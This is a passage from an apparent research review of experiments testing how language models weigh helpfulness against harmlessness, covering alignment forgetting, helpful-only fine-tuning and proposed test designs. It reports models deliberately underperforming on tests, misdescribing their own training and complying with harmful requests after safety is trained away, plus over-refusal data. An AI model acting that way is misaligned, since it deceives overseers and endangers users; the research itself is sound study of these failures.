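The shared parameters and subspaces are evidence mainly against a pure patchwork. They also give some support to the general-rule account, because a model needs a concept that covers many kinds of harm before it can follow a general rule about harm. But a model with a fixed tradeoff would also need that concept to weigh harm in general against other objectives.

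Suppose two networks both estimate the usefulness u and the harm h of an answer. The first answers whenever u − 2h is above zero. The second refuses whenever h is above 0.45, regardless of u. Removing the representation of harm would make both networks answer dangerous requests on every subject, and strengthening it would make both refuse more. Pruning, removing and adding would therefore give much the same results in both networks.

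The two networks behave differently when usefulness changes and harm doesn't. With harm (h) at 0.4, the first network answers if usefulness (u) is 0.9 but refuses if it is 0.5, while the second answers in both cases. None of the interventions tested this difference. Orgad and colleagues mainly damaged the ability to write harmful text, and that ability doesn't show how much weight a model gives to avoiding such text.

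Reward models show most clearly that general concepts and fixed weights can exist together. Whatever concepts the earlier layers have formed, the head multiplies each part of the final activation by a constant and adds up the results. During the harmful fine-tuning, the head's weight vector turned by less than half a degree and its length barely changed, although the researchers had allowed training to update it. They note that a higher learning rate or longer training might have changed it more. The model's preferences reversed across many subjects because its representation of the answers changed. The head's weights apply to thousands of internal features, not to helpfulness and harmlessness, so their stability doesn't imply a fixed tradeoff between the two objectives.

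## Continued training: what survives when objectives are added or removed

Researchers can also test whether a model's objectives are separate by training it further with one objective added or removed and checking whether the others change. To interpret the results, they need to know how much any further training would have erased anyway.

### Why alignment may be cheap to forget

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use compression to explain why models lose their alignment so easily. They call the tendency to return to the pretraining distribution *elasticity*. Their measure is the compression rate, a dataset's encoded length divided by its original length. Better prediction lowers this rate.

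Their main theorem concerns a model trained on a very large dataset, such as pretraining text, and a much smaller one, such as alignment examples. When a small amount of a third kind of data is added, the model's compression of each original dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger, compression of the alignment data changes about 1,000 times as much.

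Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both, so

F = k₁ × Δl₁ = k₂ × Δl₂,

and the stiffer spring stretches less. The size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness k, and the change in how far the model's distribution is from that dataset corresponds to the stretch Δl.

A simpler argument gives the same ratio. Suppose a model encodes a million pretraining examples and a thousand alignment examples in the fewest possible total bits. Any small change to the model then leaves the total almost the same, so a change that saves bits on one dataset must add about as many on the other. For example, saving 0.001 bits on each pretraining example saves 1,000 bits, which offsets one extra bit on each alignment example.

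This argument also reveals a problem with the theorem, in which compression of both datasets changes in the same direction. Ji and colleagues interpret this as worse compression of both, but if the total barely changes, one has to improve when the other gets worse. Their normalised measure is a constant minus the compression rate, so by their own definition an increase means *better* compression. The ratio between the changes is sound, but the theorem doesn't establish that further training makes a model lose its alignment, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

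The proof also assumes that the probabilities of possible answers follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory. It seems doubtful for alignment data, because refusals repeat a few stock phrases while pretraining text covers almost everything. The theorem also treats all the data as one collection that the model compresses together, but developers train on one dataset after another, which gives the latest dataset more influence.

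### Resistance and rebound

The experiments don't measure the inverse relationship with size directly. They test two related predictions, resistance and rebound.

*Resistance* means that a model is easier to move back towards its pretrained state than further away from it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three versions of each during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Moving back gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The largest difference was 0.227 against 0.323, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions used different answers as training data, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

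*Rebound* means that the more a model has trained in one direction, the faster it falls back when the training reverses. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews were the most positive before the negative reviews, but they declined fastest and ended up the most negative. The decline later slowed. The researchers found a similar pattern with safe and unsafe answers, and also when models trained on negative reviews first.

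A pull towards pretraining could explain the rapid decline, but not why the most positive models ended up the most negative. Such a pull would return every model to the same point, however far training had moved it.

The initial decline was faster and the later slowing more marked in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama versions pretrained on more text (2 to 3 trillion tokens). Ji and colleagues conclude that elasticity grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. However, more capable models often learn from fewer examples, so the faster decline could also mean that they learned the new behaviour more quickly.

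Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of rebound that doesn't depend on pretraining. They track the probability S that a model's answer meets some standard, such as being safe. During fine-tuning, S changes under two forces. The driving force depends on whether the new examples look more like the model's acceptable answers or its unacceptable ones. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

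−S × C₊ + (1 − S) × C₋,

where C₊ and C₋ measure how concentrated the model's acceptable and unacceptable answers are on a few choices of words.

As an invented example, suppose 90% of a model's answers are safe and its unsafe answers are varied (C₋ = 0.1). The rebound force is −0.71 if its safe answers all sound alike (C₊ = 0.8), but only −0.17 if they are varied (C₊ = 0.2). The formula also predicts that a strongly misaligned model should rebound towards safety. In experiments on safety training, Huang and colleagues found stronger rebound after training on less varied data, as the formula predicts.

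They also found that models that had lost an aligned behaviour relearned it faster than they had first learned it. This held for safety training, emergent misalignment and the tone of film reviews. Further training can therefore suppress what a model has learned without erasing it, so a model that no longer behaves safely may still retain much of its safety training.

How much alignment survives later training also depends on the new examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to single training examples, and reports that those pulling the model most strongly away from alignment tend to be the ones whose answers differ most from the aligned model's predictions. Adding alignment data to later training may not prevent this loss. *Selective Generalization* reports that it failed to prevent misalignment, while penalising changes to the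 model's answers on the alignment data worked better than more sophisticated methods.

Rapid forgetting is compatible with both main accounts. A rule against helping people cause harm and a fixed weight on harmlessness would both come mostly from a small alignment dataset, and either could be what the model loses most easily. The concept of harm should last longer because a model needs it to predict ordinary text about crime and injury, but predicting that text doesn't require the model to refuse harmful requests.

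### Compassion after helpfulness or coding data

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of new training examples, and not just their number, affects how much they erode what a model learned earlier. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions and summarising text, and another on 5,000 coding examples.

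They tested both copies on ANIMA, which covers reasoning about animal welfare, and MORU, which covers moral uncertainty more broadly. In a smaller experiment, they used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Later training | ANIMA, English | ANIMA, other languages | MORU, English | MORU, three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 38.6 | 58.0 | – |
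| Helpfulness demonstrations | 35.7 | 22.9 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Coding demonstrations | 65.2 | 48.6 | 71.9 | 51.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4 | – | – | 28.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3 | – | – | 25.9 |

Training on helpfulness demonstrations lowered one copy's English ANIMA score by about 25 points, while training on coding demonstrations caused no significant change in the other's. The gap also appeared in other languages, although all the demonstrations were in English. In one question, a farmer asks how to manage wild horses that are damaging his land. The helpfulness copy discussed culling, fencing, permits and costs. The coding copy also suggested fertility control and relocation, and noted that killing the horses humanely is difficult.

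Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both affect how a model handles advice and ethical questions, while coding relies on largely separate representations. However, they didn't measure those representations. The helpfulness copy also seems to have become worse at answering questions in general. Two of the 20 answers they checked contained garbled text, and the copy's score fell from 56% to 22% on ANIMA's control questions, which test whether a model reserves moral concern for beings that could plausibly be sentient. The coding copy scored 78%. Without a third type of training data for comparison, we can't tell whether helpfulness data are unusually damaging or coding data are unusually harmless.

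Reinforcement learning on coding also reduced compassion. The coding version's ANIMA score was half the original score, though twice that of the helpfulness version. The two versions used different reward models, which could explain some of the difference in their scores.

The results on general moral reasoning are less reliable. The coding copy scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness copy when MORU was run only in English, but slightly lower across English, Malay and Hindi. Seawell and colleagues attribute the change mainly to poor answers in Hindi. But that can't explain why the gap on the same English questions was only 2.8 points, and not statistically significant, in the multilingual run.

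A model can lose its advantage without forgetting what it learned. In the earlier study by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, the document-trained model's ANIMA score fell to 47.9% after 2,500 unrelated examples but recovered to 52.2% after 5,000. It lost its lead as the model trained on questions and answers gained 11 points, so ANIMA probably also measures how well a model answers questions.

### Removing harmlessness

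If a model keeps its objectives separate, adding or removing one should leave the others unchanged. Brazilek and Tidmarsh provide some evidence on adding an objective. Training a model on their documents about animals also made it more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. The model showed no significant change in power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, resistance to jailbreaks or general capability. Compassion seems to have spread to a related subject without affecting these other traits, but the model was small and each safety test was run only once, so the tests could easily have missed modest changes.

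Researchers remove harmlessness to build *helpful-only* models, which are supposed to comply with every request. Developers use these models to measure dangerous capabilities that an ordinary assistant would refuse to demonstrate. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) examined several existing helpful-only models, including versions of Claude, and trained others from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models.

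Suppose the only change in such a model were that its weight on harmlessness fell to zero. As with the insecure code, its answers would change only where the more harmful answer was also the more helpful one. The table compares this prediction with the findings.

| Situation | Prediction if only the weight changed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question | No hostile answers, since they are no more helpful | Some models suggested dangerous or criminal acts, or wished for fewer restrictions |
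| Instructions to refuse harmful requests | The model refuses, because following instructions is helpful | Most existing models still complied, though they could follow other instructions |
| A question about a harmful answer it has just given | The model stands by its answer | Several models often expressed regret |
| An unrelated question from a distressed user | The model still expresses sympathy | Many models ignored the distress |

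Most of the existing models also endorsed users' delusions. This result is more ambiguous, because agreeing with users might always have counted as helpful, with the weight on harmlessness preventing it. The hostile answers and the failure to follow instructions are harder to explain by the loss of that weight.

Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. When Khursheed, Sosis and Roger replaced the examples of harmful compliance with the same amount of benign data, the models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. But removing harmlessness by training a model to comply also rewards it for going along with whatever the user wants, so it may learn to agree with users in general. That could explain why the models trained on harmful compliance endorsed delusions and ignored instructions to refuse, even if their objectives had been separate before.

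The regret doesn't fit the general-rule account well either, because we wouldn't expect a model that had learned the rule "help with everything" to disavow an answer that followed it. Training seems to have changed how these models respond to a harmful request but not how they evaluate the response afterwards, which is what the patchwork account would predict.

Some harmlessness may also come from pretraining. In another experiment, the researchers trained pretrained models to follow instructions using only benign mathematics examples. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests, so a model that returns to its pretraining distribution won't necessarily become harmful. Training pretrained models to comply with harmful requests often produced more misalignment than training finished assistants the same way. The assistants' earlier alignment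 may have limited how broadly the new training generalized, much as training on beneficial traits did in OpenAI's experiment.

Character training gave more coherent results. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger wrote a constitution for a helpful-only assistant and trained models on questions about it, with or without synthetic documents. These models still complied with harmful requests, but showed less misalignment, expressed less regret and refused more often when instructed to. Haiku models trained only on the questions often cited the constitution in their reasoning. Those also trained on the documents almost never mentioned it, but generally acted as it described.

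This somewhat favours the general-rule account. A model trained only to stop refusing has to reconcile its new behaviour with the character it learned before, while a description of a helpful-only character explains why the model should comply and why it should obey an instruction to refuse. The misalignment also didn't appear to be hidden behind a trigger. The document-trained models became only slightly more misaligned after a series of harmful requests, and informal searches found no other consistent trigger.

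But the new character wasn't fully consistent. The models still often endorsed delusions, although some of their training was meant to prevent this. When asked how their developers had trained them, the document-trained models often said they had been trained to be harmless. They also deliberately did badly on arithmetic tests more often than the other models when good results would interfere with a goal. The researchers had to individually specify behaviours such as obeying instructions to refuse, because a simple description of a helpful-only assistant didn't produce them.

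## Experiments that could tell the accounts apart

The results on helpful-only models partly fit each account, as do the results of most experiments on finished assistants. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need cases where the accounts predict different answers, and they have to choose those cases before seeing what the model does.

### Many explanations for the same choices

Many rules and many weightings fit any finite set of choices. A theorem in economics shows that if a shopper's purchases at different prices never contradict one another, many utility functions explain them all. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using theorems of this kind to check whether language models are coherent, and warns that a model could pass every check and still have a terrible objective. More data may not help, because several reward functions can fit equally well even when the data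 are unlimited, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes the same problem in recovering a reward function from the behaviour of a language model trained on preferences.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in a few words. If each of the longer answer's two advantages has a weight of 0.35 and each of the shorter answer's two advantages has a weight of 0.15, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes the shorter answer win by the same margin, so a rubric that lists the four criteria without weights fits both results.

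Even a pattern without exceptions can have two explanations. Pan and colleagues gave six open models the results of comparing two answers on five criteria. The instructions told the models to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was better on at least one criterion, and banned both weights and majority voting. The models often picked a winner anyway. In the 577 cases where a model picked the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, that answer was always ahead on more criteria. The models may have followed the rule "count the criteria" or given every criterion equal weight, since the two procedures are identical on these cases.

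Weights can even imitate a strict order of priorities if each weight is a small fraction of the one before, as *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) shows. With weights of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01 on three objectives scored from 0 to 1, the first objective decides every choice between options whose scores on it differ by more than about 0.12.

A weighted sum can also predict a model's judgements well without being how the model makes them. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models which of two people was morally better, and used the answers to rate 229 single acts, then 160 people described by two acts each. Adding up the ratings of the two acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the people. But when the researchers compared groups of people whose totals were nearly equal, every model rated someone with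 one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above someone with two minor virtues. The average gap was 35 points on the Elo scale used for chess players, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. Simple addition doesn't predict this small gap, and the researchers found it only because they had matched the totals.

### The crossed-case design

Suppose researchers label a set of training requests so that a rule and a weighting always agree. The rule is "comply if the affected person consents". The weighting is "comply if the benefit exceeds 1.5 times the harm". The test then uses requests on which they disagree. (The numbers are invented.)

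| Use | Consent | Benefit | Harm | 1.5 × harm | Rule | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | 6 | 2 | 3 | Comply | Comply |
| Training | No | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Test | Yes | 3 | 4 | 6 | Comply | Refuse |
| Test | No | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Refuse | Comply |

In the test, a user could ask for help planning a three-day fast that their brother has agreed to try, or for a birthday speech that tells mildly embarrassing stories about a friend who hasn't consented. If the model helps with nearly all requests like the fast and refuses nearly all those like the speech, that is evidence against the weighting, while the opposite pattern is evidence against the rule.

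The test cases should have clear margins. With a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1.9, the weighting barely favours complying, and a small error in the model's estimate of harm would reverse its answer. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) did this in a study of simpler decisions by choosing in advance a set of situations in which two candidate strategies differed by a clear margin.

The training cases, by contrast, should include some close calls. The two training rows in the table are consistent with any exchange rate between 0.67 and 3, and a model that learned a rate of 0.7 would comply with both kinds of test request. To make the prediction definite, the training set could add requests where the benefit is 1.4 times the harm, all labelled "refuse", and requests where it is 1.6 times the harm, all labelled "comply". This would narrow the range to between 1.4 and 1.6.

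Researchers also need the model's own estimates of benefit and harm. Pan and colleagues show how much this matters with data from people who had compared pairs of answers on several criteria and then overall. When one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, they predicted that the person would prefer it overall. These predictions were wrong 0.6% of the time when based on the person's own scores for the criteria, and 28.8% of the time when based on other people's average scores. A model that weighed benefit against harm perfectly could look just as inconsistent if researchers relied on their own ratings of harm.

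With 100 separate requests of each kind, sampling error is small enough to distinguish these patterns. If the model complies with a fraction p of n requests, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 requests, this is at most 5 percentage points, when p is 0.5. An observed rate of 90% is therefore very unlikely to come from a model whose true rate is 50%. This calculation assumes that the requests are independent. If the model answers every wording of a scenario alike, ten scenarios with ten wordings each could give a standard error of up to 16 points.

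Rewording requests helps detect a patchwork of habits. A model with separate habits of writing cheerful speeches and protecting personal information might help with "a funny birthday speech about my friend" but refuse "a text disclosing private anecdotes about a third party". If it complies with 90% of requests in the first wording and 10% in the second, its 50% average reflects neither a general rule nor a fixed weighting. A model with either a rule or a weighting should give the same answer to both wordings, unless the wording changes its judgement of consent or harm. Researchers can check this by having the model rate consent and harm under each wording. If the ratings stay the same while the answers change, the result counts against both main accounts.

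### When the model puts a weight on consent

A model might also treat consent as one more thing to weigh. Suppose its score is

benefit − 1.5 × harm + c

when the affected person consents, and the same with −c when he doesn't, and that it complies when the score is above zero. The training labels fit any value of c from zero upwards, because consent always accompanies a favourable balance. If c is above 3, the model gives the same answers as the rule on both kinds of test request. If c is below 1.5, it gives the same answers as the original weighting. In between, it refuses both, which researchers might mistake for general caution.

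More extreme cases can distinguish a large weight from a rule. With a c of 5 and a benefit of 3, a model that uses the weighting helps a consenting person until the harm passes 5.3. The simple rule has no such limit. A more cautious rule might be "comply with consent unless the harm exceeds 5". Raising the benefit to 6 would move the weighting's limit to 7.3 but leave the cautious rule's limit at 5. A limit that moves with the benefit therefore counts against both rules.

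If the model keeps complying however high the harm goes, a weighting with a larger c can always fit the result. At that point the disagreement may not matter in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that researchers often don't need to find the one true reward function, because all the plausible ones might lead to the same outcome. They only need to tell the accounts apart over the range of harm that the model could encounter.

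### A precedent in grammar

Researchers have already run crossed-case experiments on grammar, where both candidate rules are easy to state. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A network could learn the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, or the correct hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. The question examples fitted both rules. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On such sentences, a network scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear one.

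All the networks were perfect on familiar sentences. The rule they applied to new ones depended on which statements they copied in a separate task. When all the copied statements had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Without any such statements, none of 50 networks learned it.

Networks that stabilised always scored close to 0% or 100%. Others switched back and forth between the rules during training, so a score of 50% could simply reflect when training stopped. When the training sentences had too few different structures, the networks memorised particular patterns instead of learning either rule. The same experiment thus produced two general rules, unstable mixtures and something close to a patchwork, depending on the data. To apply this to assistants, researchers would have to test several checkpoints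 from each training run, not only the last.

Researchers can further distinguish the accounts by adding evidence in one domain and testing in another. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a learner that classifies objects by colour and shape. An extra training example shows that shape doesn't matter, but shares no features with the test object. A learner that infers rules will now rely on colour, while one that only compares the test object with past examples won't change its answer. In the consent design, researchers could add legal requests that favour the rule over the weighting, then test medical ones. No change in the medical answers would count against a general rule. The controls could follow *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), which used training sets in English, German, Russian and Japanese. Each came in two versions of equal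 length that differed only in whether they included evidence for the hierarchical rule.

### The code-length transfer test

Prequential coding, which counts the bits needed to predict each label before training on it, offers a way to test for shared structure without first naming a rule. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a copy of a pretrained model on helpfulness data, and add up its loss on each batch before the update. Suppose the total is 900 bits.
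2. Train a second copy on harmlessness data.
3. Train that second copy on the same helpfulness data in the same order, and add up the loss again.

A fall to 600 bits would indicate shared structure, because something in the harmlessness data would have made the helpfulness labels easier to predict. That would count against a pure patchwork and entirely separate objectives. If the total stays at 900, the objectives are probably separate, which counts against a principle learned from both. A rise to 1,100 would indicate conflict, because the model would have to unlearn something. A single principle covering both datasets shouldn't cause that conflict.

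Early reward models would probably have shown a rise, because those Bai and colleagues trained only on harmlessness did worse than chance on helpfulness.

Part of any saving could come from the format of the data. Donoway and colleagues point out that a network may learn the format of the answers before it gains any real ability. A third copy should therefore train first on unrelated comparisons in the same format, such as pairs of correct and incorrect sums. If it then needs 700 bits for the helpfulness data, only 100 of the 300 bits saved came from harmlessness. Donoway and colleagues also recommend keeping the examples in the same order or averaging over several orders.

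Finding no change would also be hard to interpret if the two datasets looked very different. Bai and colleagues built a detector that compared a prompt's activations with those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Given only ten harmful prompts as examples, it achieved a score equivalent to picking out the harmful prompt in 94% of pairs containing one harmful and one ordinary prompt. When datasets are this easy to tell apart, a network could keep what it learns from each separate because the prompts differ rather than because the objectives do. Data like those for *Safe RLHF*, in which annotators judged the same answers on both objectives, would avoid this problem.

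A fall wouldn't distinguish a rule from a weighting, because both could use the same concept of harm. Measuring code length on the crossed cases could help more. Researchers could label 200 of these cases by the consent rule and again by the weighting, then train a separate copy of the finished model on each set of labels. If the consent-rule labels take 50 bits to encode and the weighting labels take 240, the model was already much closer to the rule.

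### Varying the training mix

If training sets the weights on two objectives, changing the proportions of the data should change the exchange rate gradually. Researchers could train models with shares of harmlessness data from 10% to 90% and measure the rate in each. If the rate changed smoothly in every training run, that would count against a single rule that the model follows either fully or not at all. A sudden change between neighbouring mixes, on all subjects at once, would be evidence against the fixed-tradeoff account. If the model has learned a patchwork, the rate should change subject by subject, as the data begin to cover each one.

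The test requests need a wide range of benefit-to-harm ratios. If the benefit were always 1.5 times the harm, a small shift in the exchange rate from 1.4 to 1.6 would turn every answer from "comply" to "refuse" and look like a sudden jump. Measuring the probability of complying, not just the final answer, also helps.

Each mix needs many training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 networks per mix on the question task. Average accuracy on the decisive sentences jumped from almost zero to 80% when the share of copied sentences favouring the hierarchical rule reached 10%. But individual networks at that mix split into two groups, one near 0% and the other between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, some networks learned the linear one. The mix changed the probability of learning each rule.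 A researcher who trained only one network per mix could have reported a jump at almost any point, and one who looked only at averages might have concluded that each network had learned a compromise between the two rules.

Small networks can also mislead by seeming to compromise between the rules. At a mix of 90%, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and the rest fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to learn either rule properly.

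A jump in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned a general rule either. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), models learned facts from a small dataset mixed with web text. The facts were separate, with no broader principle to discover, yet accuracy rose from 0.8% when the small dataset made up a quarter of the mix to 27.5% at 35% and 58.1% at 45%, with little variation between runs.

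Studies that vary assistants' training data have mixed results. When Bai and colleagues varied the share of harmlessness comparisons, the accuracy of their larger reward models changed steeply where one kind of data was nearly absent and very little across the mixtures in between. A weight that followed the proportions should have changed more evenly, although accuracy on each kind of comparison measures the exchange rate only indirectly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found more gradual change inside a model fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. A feature linked to toxic characters became more active as the share of incorrect answers rose, starting at 5%.

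*DataRx* (2026) added different amounts of safety data while fine-tuning three models on mathematics problems. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests too, as one would expect from a tradeoff. But adding safety data didn't simply increase a single weight on safety. With one source of data, adding more made the models *less* safe. With another, a few examples helped a lot and further ones sometimes did harm. The researchers suspect noisy examples in one dataset and narrow coverage in the other.

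*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports something similar for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that merely sound toxic. The model did best with two or three toxic prompts for each harmless one, and over-refusal remained a problem with fewer. If the additional toxic prompts had only made the model put more weight on harmlessness, over-refusal would have got worse, so they probably improved its judgement of harm.

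The amount and the proportion of data are easy to confuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes training a small Brazilian-Portuguese model with many more refusal examples but the same number of general examples. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem. This looks like a shifted balance, but the over-refusal test had only 34 prompts, so each rate had a standard error of up to 8.6 percentage points.

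Varying the mix also reveals nothing unless the objectives conflict in the cases tested. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) compared models trained on a helpfulness dataset, a safety dataset or an even mix:

| Training data | AlpacaEval (helpfulness) | Toxigen (safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 17.6% | 36.1% |
| Safety only | 6.7% | 100% |
| Even mix | 15.5% | 99.9% |

The mixed model gave up very little on either test, so these tests could show little about how it trades one objective for the other. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a check that researchers can run in advance. Two reward models, one for each objective, rank the same pairs of answers, and the researchers count how often the rankings agree. On dialogue the reward models systematically disagreed, so a tradeoff was unavoidable. On summaries they agreed about 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance,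 and there was little tradeoff to measure.

### Changing one kind of conflict

Another test changes a model's behaviour in one kind of conflict and measures all the others. Suppose a model requires the benefit to be 1.5 times the harm on every subject. Researchers fine-tune it on medical requests until it complies at 1.2 times, then measure the rate elsewhere. The accounts predict:

| What changed in the model | Medical requests | Privacy requests with consent | Privacy requests without consent |
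|---|---|---|---|
| The weight on harmlessness | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A rule about respecting consent | Lower only with consent | Lower | 1.5 |
| A medical habit | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The estimate of medical harm | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A general rule and a shifted weight on one objective would both have broad effects, so telling them apart depends on which cases change. If the model's responses to privacy requests change only when the affected person consents, a single shifted weight can't explain it. If nothing outside medicine changes, the result counts against both a general rule and a shifted weight, but not against fixed weights combined with a new estimate of medical harm. Having the model rank medical and other harms before and after fine-tuning could distinguish a new estimate from a habit specific to medical requests.

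*Safety for Whom?* (2026) ran something close to this test on two models that had learned to refuse certain political requests. The researchers added harmless political requests paired with similar ones that the models should refuse. Wrongful refusals near the boundary between the two kinds of request fell by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in the other. Correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points, and results on general harmfulness and XSTest barely changed. A lower weight on harmlessness should have affected all of these.

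The result favours a local change, but we would expect paired examples to teach a narrow lesson because they show a model exactly where one boundary lies. A stronger test would use varied medical examples without close pairs and include other subjects where the same principle applies.

### Confounds and remedies

Crossed cases are unusual by design because they separate features that normally occur together, so a model might recognise them as tests and give the answer it expects the researchers to want. Researchers can use equally unusual requests on which the rule and the weighting agree as a control. If the model's answers to those also change, recognition is a likely cause. Researchers can also base crossed cases on real conversations and compare the model's answers with its answers to versions that are obviously tests.

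**Wording and order.** In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), all but one of the open-weight models favoured whichever option came first. GLM-4-9B, one of Pan and colleagues' models, picked an unsupported winner in 81% of conflicts but picked the same answer in both orders in only 13%, so most of its apparent preferences came from the position of the answers. Researchers should therefore test both orders and several wordings. Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role throughout a test of coherence, since nobody has shown that a forecaster and an economist played by the same model should agree. The same precaution makes sense here because exchange rates shift between a school essay and a news article.

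**Random choice.** A model that picks at random and a patchwork can both comply half the time. Repeating identical prompts separates them, because a patchwork will usually give the same answer to the same wording. Noise can also distort the analysis. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by running their whole procedure on a simulated judge that added up the ratings. The procedure recovered a slope of 0.973 instead of the correct 1, so they adjusted the models' average slope from 0.862 to 0.889. Researchers could do the same with a simulated rule-follower, weigher and patchwork to check that their method can distinguish the three.

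Models differ in capability, and one that misreads a request may seem to have different values. When Pan and colleagues stated which answer was better on each criterion, all six models got every clear case right. When the models had to work this out from the text, they got only 45% to 75% right. With reasoning switched on, three models broke the decision rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. Stating the benefit, harm and consent explicitly in some of the test requests would show whether a model fails to apply a principle or doesn't see that it applies. Researchers should also compare models only once they do equally well on cases where the accounts agree.

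A model might choose the consent rule over a threshold of 1.5 times the harm only because consent is more familiar from pretraining, whatever the training examples favour. Models also have defaults for cases that their instructions don't settle. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) had models compare bundles of items when the stated preferences left the answer open. In 70% to 100% of responses to these cases, the models favoured the bundle with the highest-ranked item and didn't mention that they had assumed this rule.

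Testing the model on the crossed cases before training would reveal such defaults. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with an unfamiliar rule, such as "comply if the request concerns an even number of people", against the same weighting. They could also give the model documents that explain the principle, as Li and colleagues did with the documents about cheese. If a model learns the rule only when it is familiar or when documents have explained it, the examples are selecting a principle the model already has, and the experiment doesn't show that examples alone would produce one.
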